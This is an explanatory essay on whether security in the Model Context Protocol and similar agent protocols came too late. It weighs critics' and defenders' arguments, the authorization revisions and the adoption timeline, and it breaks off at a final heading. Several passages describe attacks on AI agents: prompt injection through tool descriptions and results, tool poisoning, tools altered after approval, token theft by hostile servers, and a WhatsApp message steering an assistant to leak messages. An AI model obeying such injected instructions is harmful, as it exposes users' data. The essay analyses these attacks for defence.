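# Was the Security of AI Agent Protocols Added Too Late?

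## What agent protocols do and what it means to add security late

An agent protocol is a shared set of rules by which an AI application finds and uses outside software, such as a calendar, a database or another company's agent. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released on 25 November 2024. Any application that follows MCP can call any tool that follows it, so a chatbot can search a user's email, or a coding assistant can look up a bug report, without anyone writing a connector for that pair of programs. Related protocols include Agent2Agent, which Google announced in April 2025 to let agents find one another and exchange tasks.

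The first version of MCP had no authorization framework, meaning no standard way for a tool to check who was calling it and what that caller was allowed to do. Its maintainers published one four months later and have reworked it in three further revisions, the latest dated 28 July 2026. Critics say the maintainers added security as an afterthought, once the industry had committed to the protocol. Defenders reply that the maintainers built it up deliberately, as they learned from real use what the protocol needed. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "too late" means, and both parts require some knowledge of how MCP works.

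### One tool call, from request to answer

MCP reduces the work of connecting applications to tools. Connecting M applications to N tools one pair at a time takes up to M × N custom integrations, as Li, Wu and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, so ten applications and a hundred tools need 110 implementations instead of up to 1,000 integrations. OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, which ran from 2023 to 2024, met a similar need under tighter limits. Each plugin ran on its provider's machines, and OpenAI reviewed it before publication. MCP has no mandatory review, and an MCP tool may run on the user's computer with the user's access to files. Li and colleagues consider both differences security disadvantages of the newer design.

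Every MCP exchange involves three pieces of software. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that communicates with only one server over MCP, so a host connected to five servers runs five clients.

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant whether to take a coat in San Francisco. The Model Context Protocol documentation uses a weather tool as an example, and the call works roughly as follows. The client has already requested the weather server's list of tools, which gives each tool's name (here "weather_current"), a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The host merges this list with the lists from its other servers and makes the whole set available to the language model. The model uses the question and the list to output a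 request for "weather_current" with the location "San Francisco" and imperial units. The model has no connection to the server, so the host intercepts the request and routes it to the right client, which sends it on. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text, which the host adds to the model's context, and the model then writes its answer about the coat.

Outside text therefore enters the model's context twice, as the tool's description and as the tool's result. Either can carry a prompt injection, which is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Prompt injection works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream, with no reliable boundary between them. A login alone doesn't prevent it, since a server can check every caller's identity and still return hostile text. Any assessment of MCP's security therefore has to consider separately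 who may call a tool and how the tool's text can affect the model.

The design also divides the work of security unevenly. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policies, obtains the user's consent and keeps servers from seeing one another's data, while the first design principle is that servers should be "extremely easy to build". This division is sensible for consent, because a few large companies make the popular hosts and many people write servers. It suits access control less well, because only the server can reject unauthorized callers. Every protection of that kind therefore adds work to servers, the part the designers most wanted to keep easy to build.

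### Local servers and remote servers

A client can reach a server in two standard ways. With the stdio transport, which the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) page defines, the client starts the server as a subprocess, a separate program on the same machine. The two exchange lines of text over standard input and standard output, the channels that an operating system gives every program. With the HTTP transport, the server has a web address, usually runs on someone else's machine, and typically handles many clients at once.

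The local form of the Model Context Protocol came first. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* (2025), a podcast interview, co-creator David Soria Parra said the idea came from his frustration at copying material between Claude Desktop and his code editor. On launch day, the software developer Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described servers as processes that the desktop app runs and communicates with over standard input and output. Anthropic was already planning for remote use, and promised in its own *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) that toolkits for deploying remote servers to whole organizations would come "soon".

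A stdio server does not need a network login because its only caller is the program that launched it. That program normally runs under the account of a person who has already logged in to the computer, so asking them to prove their identity to a program they just started would add little. One of MCP's creators told Latent Space that with stdio "you run locally and you can do whatever you want anyway". There is also a technical obstacle, because MCP's authorization travels in HTTP headers and standard input has none.

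The server may still need a credential for whatever service it connects to. If the weather company charges for its data, the user gives the server a key through an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. A local server that requires no login can still do harm, because it can often read whatever its user can read. The risk is that the user runs the wrong program, and checking the caller's identity does not prevent that.

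A request to an HTTP server, by contrast, can come from anywhere. If the server gives access to a mailbox and doesn't check who is asking, anyone who learns its address can read the mail. Some remote servers don't need this check. Stack Overflow's developer guide *Is that allowed?* (2026) gives the example of Context7, which serves documentation and doesn't let callers change anything. But most servers let clients take actions, so they need to identify whose request they are handling.

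The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Implementations that use HTTP "should" follow its framework, while those that use stdio "should not" and should instead take credentials from the environment. In standards writing, "should" marks a strong recommendation that an implementer may depart from for good reason. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the first version of the framework, dated 26 March 2025, contains the same three rules. Sixteen months of hardening changed what a compliant login involves, but authorization is still optional.

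### Logging in with OAuth

MCP relies on OAuth 2.1 for remote servers. OAuth 2.1 is a draft web standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. For example, a user might want Claude Desktop to read their Gmail through an MCP server run by Google. The MCP client in Claude Desktop would be the OAuth client, and the MCP server would be the resource server, which holds the data. A separate authorization server, in this case Google's login service, would issue access tokens, which are strings of characters that represent permission.

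The client first sends a request with no token. The MCP server rejects it and points to a document that names the authorization server. The client contacts that authorization server and opens its login page in the user's browser. The user enters the password there, where the client cannot see it, and approves a stated set of permissions, such as reading mail but not sending it. The browser returns a short-lived code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches the token to every later request. Each time, the MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it specifically for this MCP server.

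That last check matters because these are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. Stack Overflow compares them to car keys. The user might also connect to a weather server run by a thief. If both servers accept tokens from the same authorization server, and the token doesn't specify which server it is for, the thief could take the token the client sent to the weather server and use it to open the mailbox. To prevent this, the client names the server it wants a token for in a field called a resource indicator, so that every other server can refuse the token.

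The remaining step, client registration, has given MCP more trouble than it gives most of the web. Before an authorization server can ask a user to approve "Claude Desktop", it needs a record of that application and of the address where it should send the authorization code. Ordinarily a developer registers the application by hand with each service. That works for a known group of applications, but MCP is meant to let any client connect to any server, including one that the client's developer has never heard of. Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) lets the application register itself automatically, but the Model Context Protocol tutorial warns that unauthenticated DCR lets anyone register any client. The newer method is the Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), a web page that describes the application and whose address serves as its identifier. The authorization server fetches the page instead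 of keeping a registration for every new client.

When announcing the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization. That is a real burden for a protocol whose servers were meant to be extremely easy to build, and it would have been one in 2024 too.

### How quickly MCP spread

When Anthropic launched MCP, it named two companies that had integrated the protocol, Block and Apollo, and a handful of coding-tool makers that were working with it. Larger commitments came the following spring. On 26 March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support for its rival's protocol, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Support was available immediately in OpenAI's toolkit for building agents and was planned for the ChatGPT desktop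 app. By 10 April Google had adopted MCP for its Gemini models, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol* (2025). In December 2025 MCP moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, which put the protocol under vendor-neutral stewardship.

The first authorization framework came out on the same day that OpenAI announced it was adopting the protocol, the second big AI company to do so. By then, use among developers had been growing for four months. Whether the framework preceded wide adoption is therefore less clear than either side suggests.

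The usual measure of growth since then is downloads of MCP's software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build clients and servers. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) reported more than 90 million downloads for November 2025 and more than 700 million for the 30 days to 23 November 2026 in *Two Years of MCP Builders*. In July 2026, the maintainers reported close to half a billion a month, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gave over 400 million. Neither announcement explains the difference, which may come from counting different kits or different weeks, but the trend is upward with either figure.

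Download counts don't measure the number of users or servers. An automated build system can fetch the same library hundreds of times a day for one developer, while a single installed server can handle requests from a million people. Install counts are incomplete. In *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), the data vendor AgentMarketIndex counted 78,140 servers in public listings in early December 2026 but found install counts for fewer than a third of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of all measured installs. Tool calls are closer to a measure of actual use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but it gives no starting number, and one user request often produces several calls.

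These figures do show that most of the growth is recent. Of the 5 billion SDK downloads that Soria Parra and Delimarsky report, more than 4.5 billion came in the second year. Wide adoption dates to spring 2025 if the measure is when OpenAI and Google decided to support MCP, but download volume could reasonably put it a year later, which would make most of MCP's protections early.

### Three meanings of "retrofitted"

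To call a protection retrofitted can mean any of three things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

*Late:* the protection came after wide adoption.

*Breaking:* adding the protection stopped existing systems from working until someone changed them.

*Foreseeable:* the need for the protection was known at launch.

A protection was late if it came after wide adoption, for which one must choose a date. Whether it was a breaking change depends on what happened to older software. The most serious charge is that the need for it was foreseeable, since a designer can hardly be blamed for missing a need that nobody could see. That charge requires evidence from November 2024 or earlier.

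A small item from the July 2026 revision shows that the tests can give different results. A client may deal with several authorization servers, and a hostile one can trick it into handing over a login code that an honest one issued. The new rule says that an authorization server should include its own identifier in its reply, and that the client must compare this identifier with the one it recorded at the start. This protection was late on any reading, with downloads near half a billion a month, but it did not break older authorization servers. If a server does not advertise the feature and sends no identifier, the client proceeds as before, so the old server keeps working but that login does not get the new check.

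It is harder to judge whether the need for this check was foreseeable. The web standard behind it, RFC 9207, dates from 2022, so OAuth specialists knew of the weakness well before MCP existed. But MCP did not use OAuth at launch, and it connected programs on one machine, so there were no login codes to steal. The need was foreseeable only to the extent that remote servers were, and Anthropic had promised remote servers on the day MCP launched.

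The tests apply to individual protections, not whole revisions. The July 2026 revision broke existing software, mainly by removing sessions, which servers used to keep track of a client from one request to the next. The maintainers removed sessions to let servers handle more traffic, so this breakage should not be attributed to security. A protection's status can also change. The maintainers expect a later revision to require authorization servers to include the identifier, and a check that has so far broken nothing could then shut out servers that still omit it.

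## The critics' case that adoption outran security

The critics' best-known line adapts an older joke, "The S in IoT stands for security." IoT is the Internet of Things, meaning internet-connected thermostats, cameras and other devices. The abbreviation has no S, and many of the devices had little security. Erdman (2017), in *There is No S for Security in IoT*, presented it as a joke IT workers already knew. Nobody seems sure who made it up. Romeo, in *How to put the S (for security) into your IoT development*, had seen it credited to Tim Kadlec. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in *A Fun Line About the Internet of Things*, called it an established saying and asked readers for its source.

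By 8 April 2025 the joke was being applied to MCP. Cross (2025), in *The “S” in MCP Stands for Security*, described four dangers. In command injection, a careless server passes outside text to the operating system's command line, so whoever controls the text can run commands. In tool poisoning, a tool's description hides instructions to the model. A tool can also change its definition after the user has approved it, and a hostile server can interfere with calls meant for a trusted server connected to the same application. Cross blamed MCP's lack of an authentication standard, "context encryption" and a way to check whether anyone had tampered with a tool.

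Little of this was original research. Invariant Labs, an agent-security company, had described the last three attacks a few days earlier, as its researcher Beurer-Kellner pointed out in the Hacker News thread on *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*. The claim that "over 43%" of tested servers had unsafe commands came from *MCP Servers* (2025), a post by the security-testing company Equixly. Cross recommended some ordinary precautions, such as locking each tool to a specific version, and then a scanning product at ScanMCP.com. Some readers in the Hacker News thread could find no other trace of Cross and suspected that the article was marketing for the scanner. They had no proof, and the article's claims can be assessed without settling that question.

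The 43% figure is weaker than it looks. Equixly did not report how many servers it tested, and its figures for command injection (43%), unrestricted fetching of web addresses (30%), access to files outside the permitted folders (22%) and other problems (5%) add up to exactly 100%. Rates per server would not normally add up to 100%, because one server can have several flaws. So 43% may be command injection's share of the flaws found rather than the share of servers with that flaw.

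### What the March 2025 revision had already changed

The complaint about authentication was out of date when the article appeared. The Model Context Protocol's changelog for 26 March 2025 begins with an authorization framework built on OAuth 2.1. Equixly's objection on 29 March to session identifiers in web addresses was also out of date, because they belonged to an HTTP transport that the maintainers had replaced three days earlier.

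Still, the critics were right in April 2025 that the protocol was "not secure by default", though wrong that it had "no authentication standard". The optional framework covered only HTTP servers, and Willison (2025) noted on 9 April, in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, that most servers at the time were local. The document the maintainers published in March also did not add a login to servers written before then.

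The revision added annotations that let a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these did not solve the problem of altered tools, because a dishonest server can apply the wrong label. The encryption complaint is harder to judge because Cross never explained what "context encryption" would protect that normal web encryption doesn't.

### The argument behind the slogan

A list of flaws does not show that security came too late. For that, critics need an argument about the order of events, and when their various statements are put together it runs as follows:

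1. MCP was simple to adopt, so it spread before anyone had secured it.
2. It left authentication to the people who built clients and servers, and many of them skipped it.
3. The risks were familiar from earlier protocols, so the designers could have prepared for them.
4. Once many servers were running, later protections reached them slowly or not at all.

Critics conclude that MCP needed its protections before release. julsimon comes closest to making the whole argument in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices*, an essay written while the June 2025 revision was current. julsimon argues that MCP's designers put ease of adoption ahead of robustness, and that the simplicity which lets a developer connect a tool in an afternoon becomes a liability once the tool handles millions of requests.

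The US National Security Agency reached a similar judgment in May 2026, writing in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that MCP's "rapid proliferation has outpaced the development of its security model". The agency explained that ready-made frameworks let developers deploy a server quickly without understanding the security implications, and that a harmless weather server may later handle sensitive data about the people at a location. Gentyala (2026) had made the same complaint about adoption two months earlier, in *The Agentic Trust Deficit*.

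Attempts to quantify the danger have been less convincing. In October 2025 VentureBeat reported on an analysis of 281 servers by the firm Pynt, which put the probability of exploitation at 92% for a setup with ten MCP plugins. Pynt found that 72% of servers had sensitive capabilities and 13% accepted untrusted input, and the danger arises when a setup has both. If someone picks ten servers at random, the chance that at least one accepts untrusted input is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. The chance of having both cannot be higher than that, so the 92% must depend on some further assumption. It also seems to measure how many setups attackers could exploit rather than how many they will.

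### Security left to implementers

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), part of the launch specification, stated that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core" and that clients and servers could negotiate their own arrangements. The protocol's *Specification* (2024) did contain security principles. Hosts had to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, and implementers had to treat tools as arbitrary code execution. But the *Specification* acknowledged that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The NSA quoted the same concession from a later version in 2026.

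By then the maintainers had published three more revisions, but the NSA found that much of the security was still left to implementers. MCP did not require sessions to be tied to an identity or access tokens to expire or rotate, and developers decided what to log. Many implementations had no authentication, and those that had it often failed to distinguish permission to read a record from permission to delete it. The agency called MCP "promising, but still maturing", and said its security depended more on the discipline of implementers than on guarantees in the protocol. It assessed the November 2025 revision, so its findings do not reflect the changes made in July 2026.

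Similarly, *Systematization of Knowledge*, a 2025 survey of MCP attacks and defenses by Gaire, Gyawali and other university researchers, described MCP's security posture as "underdeveloped." It found that many vendors leave hardening to integrators or end users instead of enforcing basic safeguards.

In *MCP is Not Secure*, written for the authorization company AuthZed, Kim (2025) argues that even a perfect login would leave server developers with a large decision about what each permission allows. The permissions that a user approves at login are called scopes. The server must check for a scope such as "records", but its developer still has to decide whether that scope lets a junior employee's assistant read a customer's file or delete it. Kim wants servers to check permissions at each tool call as well as at the start of a session.

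This describes the gap fairly, but it is a weak criticism of MCP in particular, and Kim accepts that the protocol "isn't broken". OAuth divides the work in the same way, and only the company that owns the records knows who should be able to delete them. A protocol could provide a standard way to express such rules, which the NSA also found missing, but the company would still have to write them.

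Critics disagree about why the designers left authentication out. Lane (2025) argues in *No Auth on Initial MCP Was Not A Bug* that they did so deliberately, because AI companies wanted the widest possible access to corporate data and access control would have restricted it. Lane cites no statement or document from the designers. The launch text suggests otherwise, since it describes ways to add authentication as under consideration and invites public discussion. julsimon's more modest claim, that the designers thought authentication unnecessary for a first release, fits the record better.

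### Old mistakes and new ones

MCP belongs to a long line of systems that let one program call functions in another. julsimon traces them from UNIX remote procedure calls in 1982 to gRPC in 2016, and argues that MCP's designers ignored the lessons of each. The clearest security example is SOAP, a protocol for web services, whose WS-Security standard let developers attach security tokens to each message. Most of the essay's other lessons concern data types, error handling, tracing and cost, which may be good reasons to call MCP immature but have little to do with whether its security came late.

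The NSA compared MCP with early web protocols, which also gave implementers a lot of freedom and little guidance on safe use. Gaire and colleagues compared it with browser extensions and with npm and PyPI, the public libraries that programmers download code from. All of these grew by being open, and their operators added stronger signing and checks on publishers after malicious uploads forced them to. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at the security company Enkrypt AI, told VentureBeat that MCP had repeated a mistake found "in every major protocol rollout: insecure defaults".

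These precedents support the critics' case less than the critics suppose. They do suggest that the designers could have foreseen the problem. But if every major protocol added security only after it spread, and the web and npm still became indispensable, then successful protocols usually develop this way. Critics would need to show that the delay did more harm with agent protocols.

For access control, the evidence of foresight is stronger than an analogy. The launch *Overview* records the gap in a section headed "Auth", so the designers knew in November 2024 that authentication was missing and might be needed. People can still dispute how urgent it was for a protocol that mostly connected programs on one machine.

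Prompt injection is harder to fix than command injection, which Willison called an implementation error that developers can easily correct. He observed in April 2025 that people had known about prompt injection for more than two and a half years, since well before MCP's launch, and that nobody had a convincing defense. It can occur whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text, whether or not MCP connects the model to those tools. For example, a stranger could send a WhatsApp message containing instructions that cause an assistant connected to the app to leak its user's messages. Willison did think some precautions were available. Clients could warn users when a tool's description changes, and developers could treat the specification's recommendation of human approval as a requirement. But it is hard to blame the designers for failing to include a cure in 2024, because the risk was foreseeable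 but nobody knew how to eliminate it.

Some of the critics also see parts of the problem as new. The NSA wrote that agent systems bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defenses don't adequately address, which is hard to reconcile with its comparison to the early web. One of its reasons is that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients send requests and servers respond. That is true of sampling, a feature that lets a server request output from the host's model, but in an ordinary tool call the client still sends the request. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) gives a better reason. Developers update AI models so often that the protocol's attack surface changes within months, which makes the risk that remains after protocol-level protections less predictable than it was for the early internet. On that view, authentication is essential to MCP but unlikely to be enough.

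### Why repair may be slow

A specification binds only those who choose to follow it, and owners of working servers have little reason to rewrite them. In October 2025, VentureBeat reported that thousands of servers without authentication were still in production, though it gave no source for the number. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, raised the same worry in November 2026 about servers built under older rules.

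Developers who did keep up sometimes had to do the work twice. In the March 2025 framework's main example, the MCP server also acted as the authorization server. Twelve weeks later the maintainers separated the two roles, partly to fit the OAuth systems companies already had, as the OAuth specialist Parecki (2025) explained. Developers who had followed the example then had to rebuild their logins. After the July 2026 revision, Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warned that responsibility had shifted again, this time from the protocol to developers and their endpoints. A new 12-month deprecation policy keeps that design in place until at least mid-2027.

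Some critics who make this argument get the dates wrong. VentureBeat wrote in January 2026 that authorization arrived "six months after widespread deployment", but the authorization framework came out four months after launch. The error may have come from the October article, which correctly said that the framework had come out about six months before the article was published.

More than nine-tenths of MCP's downloads came in its second year, when an authorization framework already existed. Servers left over from the first four months therefore cannot make up most of the insecure servers now running, unless very few people built new ones later. The critics would do better to argue that early choices set expectations. Developers got used to servers without logins, and making authorization compulsory now would make many existing servers violate the specification. The same reasoning strengthens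 claims about other early decisions. Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports that OX Security blames one such design choice for exposing up to 200,000 servers.

### Commercial interests and the three tests

Several critics sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Equixly (2026) advertises automated security testing for MCP servers, and AuthZed sells the kind of permission system that Kim recommends. The critics also mean different things by "too late", as the table shows.

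| Critic | Commercial interest in MCP security | Test relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | Promotes ScanMCP.com | Foreseeable |
| Equixly | Sells MCP security testing | Foreseeable |
| julsimon | None apparent | Late and foreseeable |
| NSA | None | Late, and partly foreseeable |
| Gaire and colleagues | None apparent | Foreseeable |
| Willison | None apparent | None: the risk was known, but had no fix |
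| Kim | AuthZed sells authorization software | None: the gap is still open |
| Baer, in VentureBeat | Works for a security company | Late and foreseeable |
| Gentyala | Security consultant at HCLTech | Late |
| Lane | None apparent | Foreseeable, and deliberate |

None of the critics relies mainly on the argument that new protections broke existing systems, although the rebuilt logins of June 2025 would have been an example. The commercial interests matter most for figures that outsiders cannot reproduce, such as the 43% and the 92%. They matter much less for the claim that MCP launched without authentication and still makes authorization optional, which anyone can confirm in the specification.

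## The defenders' case that iteration was deliberate

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, who created MCP at Anthropic, agree with their critics that the protocol launched without a standard login. In interviews since spring 2025, they have said that they knew it was missing, that a program running on the user's own machine didn't need it, and that a bad rule in a protocol does more lasting damage than a missing one. Readers can check this account against the project's GitHub discussions, where developers propose and review changes to the specification.

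### Why the first version ran locally

MCP's two creators began work in July 2024, prompted by the local problem of copying text between two desktop programs. They told Latent Space that MCP was "not part of a big strategy". A year after launch, the maintainers called it a "little open-source experiment" in Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025).

Soria Parra gave his fullest explanation of the missing login in March 2026, on the Stack Overflow podcast episode *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP*. He made the familiar point that a local server hardly needs a login, and added that the team had anticipated remote servers and knew roughly that these would need authentication. But he said that knowing you will need something is different from knowing how to build it, which "you need to learn along the way". The team learned that OAuth's way of registering clients did not suit clients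 and servers that had never connected before, so they had to add to OAuth.

If that is right, a login system designed in autumn 2024 would probably have been wrong, and the maintainers would have had to replace it after people had built on it.

Soria Parra's description of the first version as "local only" was true of Claude Desktop but not of the specification, which also included the HTTP transport that the maintainers replaced in March 2025. One of MCP's creators told Latent Space that, with this transport, a developer deployed a server, and a client connected to it and stayed connected indefinitely. So MCP launched with a way to run remote servers but no standard way to protect them. Anthropic nevertheless announced it as a way to build "secure, two-way connections".

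People found the registration problem by reading drafts, well before many remote servers were in use. A contributor posted the first authorization proposal eleven days after launch, and a reviewer asked how a client would get its identifier from a login service it had no prior contact with. By the end of January 2025, the draft specification recommended Dynamic Client Registration. The team did have to learn about the problem, but apparently more from reviewers than from deployments. Reviewers could have read a draft before launch if Anthropic had published one.

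### A small specification as a policy

One of the creators told Latent Space that protocol designers have to be extremely conservative, because "adding is easy" but undoing a mistake breaks the software that depends on it. The creator favored standardizing only what designers are certain about and letting people improvise the rest until they agree on what belongs in the core.

MCP's creators gave API keys as an example. Some services identify a caller by a secret string that the user pastes in, and people had asked for MCP to support this directly. The creators checked the OAuth draft and found that it already allowed this, since a server's login page could be a single box for pasting the key. They admitted this was not very convenient, but they didn't add a second login method because every client and server would have had to support it. They applied the same test to finer-grained permissions,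 such as letting an assistant read only certain emails. The idea sounded sensible, but they wanted a concrete case that the existing rules couldn't handle before adding new ones.

In *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation* (Soria Parra and Li, 2025), a podcast for the venture capital firm a16z, Soria Parra said that passing an API key to a local server through an environment variable was usable but "not exactly great", and that for remote servers it was impossible. The team was therefore tackling one problem at a time, starting with the largest obstacle, which was whether a caller may use a given server, and leaving questions of identity, such as which agent is acting on whose behalf, for later. He added that he was not an expert in identity or authorization, and that people from Microsoft, Okta and AWS were driving that part of the specification.

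By July 2026 Soria Parra also had a historical precedent. In MLOps Community's *What an Anthropic Engineer Thinks About MCP* (2026), he pointed out that HTTP 1.0 did not work well and that everyone ended up using 1.1. He supposed that the designers of HTTP/2 knew it had shortcomings but shipped it because it was good enough and a third version could fix them. On this view, standards solve most problems and leave some for later. The essayist julsimon had read the history of protocols as forty years of lessons that MCP's designers ignored, while Soria Parra reads it as evidence that first versions are normally incomplete. Both readings seem fair within limits.

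In the same interview, Soria Parra said that in designing MCP the team was "mostly obsessed with adoption", because adoption makes or breaks a protocol. For the first six months the key principle was that MCP should be very simple to implement, and the team kept testing whether a language model could write a working SDK from the specification alone. This confirms the critics' first premise, that simplicity was a strategy for spreading the protocol. It doesn't show that the team left out authorization for the same reason, and Soria Parra attributes that omission to MCP's initial local use. The maintainers also released the first authorization framework within those six months, so the principle did not stop them from adding one.

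The maintainers did not follow the policy very consistently for authorization. One of the creators told Latent Space that they usually waited for someone to demonstrate a practical problem, but that authorization had been "a bit more top down". That weakens the claim that each protection was a response to real use, though it strengthens the claim that the maintainers acted deliberately.

The team was much less cautious about sessions. It built them into the protocol because it believed agents would increasingly need to keep track of earlier steps, and in spring 2025 it defended this as one of its most contentious decisions. In July 2026 the maintainers removed sessions, and Soria Parra told MLOps Community that this was a part "we kind of got wrong." Critics could reasonably ask why the fear of irreversible mistakes applied to logins and not to sessions. He would presumably answer that sessions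 came naturally with local servers, where a client always talks to one running program.

Finally, adding security later is not always easy. The contributor who wrote the first authorization proposal noted under "Breaking Changes" that any server requiring authentication would produce errors with older clients. Existing servers would keep working, which would limit the damage, but the number of older clients grew every week the maintainers waited.

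### What the launch specification asked of hosts

Defenders can also point out that the launch documents did not ignore security. A blog post from January 2025, *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?* (2025), reproduces the principles in full, under four headings:

- **User consent and control.** Users must understand and agree to all data access and operations, and keep control over what they share.
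- **Data privacy.** Hosts must get consent before exposing a user's data to a server, and must not send that data elsewhere without it.
- **Tool safety.** Hosts must get consent before invoking any tool, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorize it.
- **Sampling controls.** When a server asks to use the host's model, the user must approve the request and should control the prompt and how much of the result the server sees.

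These are specific and address real dangers. Suppose an assistant follows a hostile message and tries to email a customer list to a stranger. If the host shows the user the recipient and the attachment and waits for approval, the user has a chance to stop the email. The designers also chose deliberately to give this job to the host. Soria Parra, speaking with Li, said they moved as much complexity as they could to the client side.

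But writing down a principle does not enforce it. A request to run a tool contains no proof that a person approved it, so the server cannot distinguish a host that asked for approval from one that didn't. The launch text acknowledged this, and its implementation guidelines used the weaker word "should". By contrast, a server that requires a valid access token rejects every request without one, whatever the client's developer intended.

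The sampling rules come closest to a security control, because the protocol itself limits how much of the model's prompts a server can see. The principles are weakest on the critics' main complaint, which concerns who may call a remote server. They give hosts detailed instructions about consent but cover access to remote servers in one line, a recommendation to "implement appropriate access controls and data protections".

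Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that much of the problem of hostile text is inherent in language models. He accepted that MCP "amplifies this problem" by connecting models to more outside material, and described how a protocol might help. One working group was considering a rule that a client handling healthcare data may connect to only one server, so that no other server can receive the data. Another idea was to label data so that clients can judge how far to trust it. Both were still plans sixteen months after MCP's launch.

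He makes a similar argument about malicious servers. Someone who downloads a package from npm doesn't know what the code will do, and HTTP doesn't show whether a website is trustworthy. Even a website's security certificate only confirms who runs the site. He advised IT departments to keep a list of trusted servers and verify that each copy matches the approved one. In spring 2025, the creators had told Latent Space that they did not yet know how users of an open protocol could tell safe servers from suspicious ones. A year later, the answer relied on curated marketplaces and company lists, which are outside the protocol.

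### The drafts of winter 2024–25

Nearly all of these interviews appeared after the criticism had started, when it was easy to call the decision deliberate in hindsight. The maintainers' actions before Equixly and Cross published their complaints in late March and early April 2025 are better evidence.

Within days of the launch, a developer opened a GitHub discussion called *Authentication*, noting that the specification had none and that Alex Albert of Anthropic had said on Twitter that remote support was being built. Someone, evidently one of the maintainers, replied that they had "thought a bit about this, but definitely not enough" to put something in the specification. The same person outlined a scheme but admitted that it was perhaps too bespoke and looked suspiciously like OAuth. Other participants, including the login company Auth0, recommended OAuth, with MCP servers as resource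 servers.

k6l3 (2024), a GitHub contributor, submitted the first full proposal on 6 December 2024. It sent credentials inside MCP's own messages and offered two methods, one of them based on OAuth. Spahr-Summers approved it within three days and wanted to "unblock this ASAP". Soria Parra called the direction great but held the proposal back because he expected several rounds of revision. "Once it's in, it's hard to change", he wrote. He also wanted a separate place for draft rules so that nobody would confuse them with the published version.

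The delay improved the design. A developer who had built an MCP server for the home-automation system Home Assistant pointed out that the proposal would not let it reuse Home Assistant's working login system. Web software normally looks for credentials in HTTP headers, but the proposal would have hidden them inside MCP messages. Another reviewer, Jared Hanson, suggested sending users directly to an ordinary OAuth login page. On 8 January 2025 Soria Parra, writing as dsp-ant (2025), opened a replacement, pull request 133, that moved authentication to the HTTP layer. He described it as filling "an important gap in the protocol" and merged it into the draft specification on 29 January. The changelog for the March revision from the Model Context Protocol maintainers cites that pull request for the authorization framework.

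A public draft existed about two months before the best-known criticism, so the charge that the maintainers acted only under pressure from security critics is wrong. Users had asked for authentication almost immediately, but the designers had already written in the launch specification that they were considering it.

The record shows that the creators deliberately deferred authorization, but it gives less support to the idea that they had a staged plan. In December they had a rough sketch for adding it, but no settled method, date or sequence of steps.

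The Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers also passed over good advice. In January, Hanson told dsp-ant that the proposal confused two logins, one from the client to the MCP server and another from that server to the service it relied on. He recommended treating the MCP server as a resource server and having a separate OAuth server issue tokens. Three weeks later, the maintainers merged a draft whose main example still had the MCP server issue tokens itself. They adopted the separation only in June. They had a reason for their original choice, because many early servers were wrappers around someone else's service and had to keep that service's credentials secret, but Hanson's design handled that case too. The maintainers did not need experience from wide use to make this correction.

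### The specialists who came to correct it

Defenders say that identity experts joined the work because there was something concrete to correct. The best evidence is from spring 2025. Den Delimarsky, who helped rewrite the framework, argued in den.dev's *Improving The Model Context Protocol Authorization Spec* that the March version "sets us on that path" toward proper protection but asked too much of ordinary developers, most of whom are not security experts, because they had to build parts of an OAuth login from scratch. When the revised rules came out in June, Delimarsky thanked 29 contributors on den.dev, including Aaron Parecki, whose proposal to separate the two roles shaped the new version, and Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard.

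Assembling that group for an unreleased protocol from a single company would have been hard. Still, Auth0 had offered to help soon after launch, before there was a draft to correct, and Hanson was reviewing proposals that winter. By the time the larger group took part, OpenAI and Google had adopted MCP, so companies that sell login services had a strong reason to care about it. A draft published in late 2024 might have attracted some of the same people, though probably fewer.

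The maintainers don't claim their first attempt was sufficient. Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*, a December 2025 interview with Soria Parra and others, lists "why the March spec wasn't enterprise-ready (and how June fixed it)" among its topics. In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* reported that security had been a heavy focus of the latest release cycle and called the result "significant progress in a very short span". Defenders see these repeated corrections as the process working as intended.

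### Varda's comparison with OpenAPI

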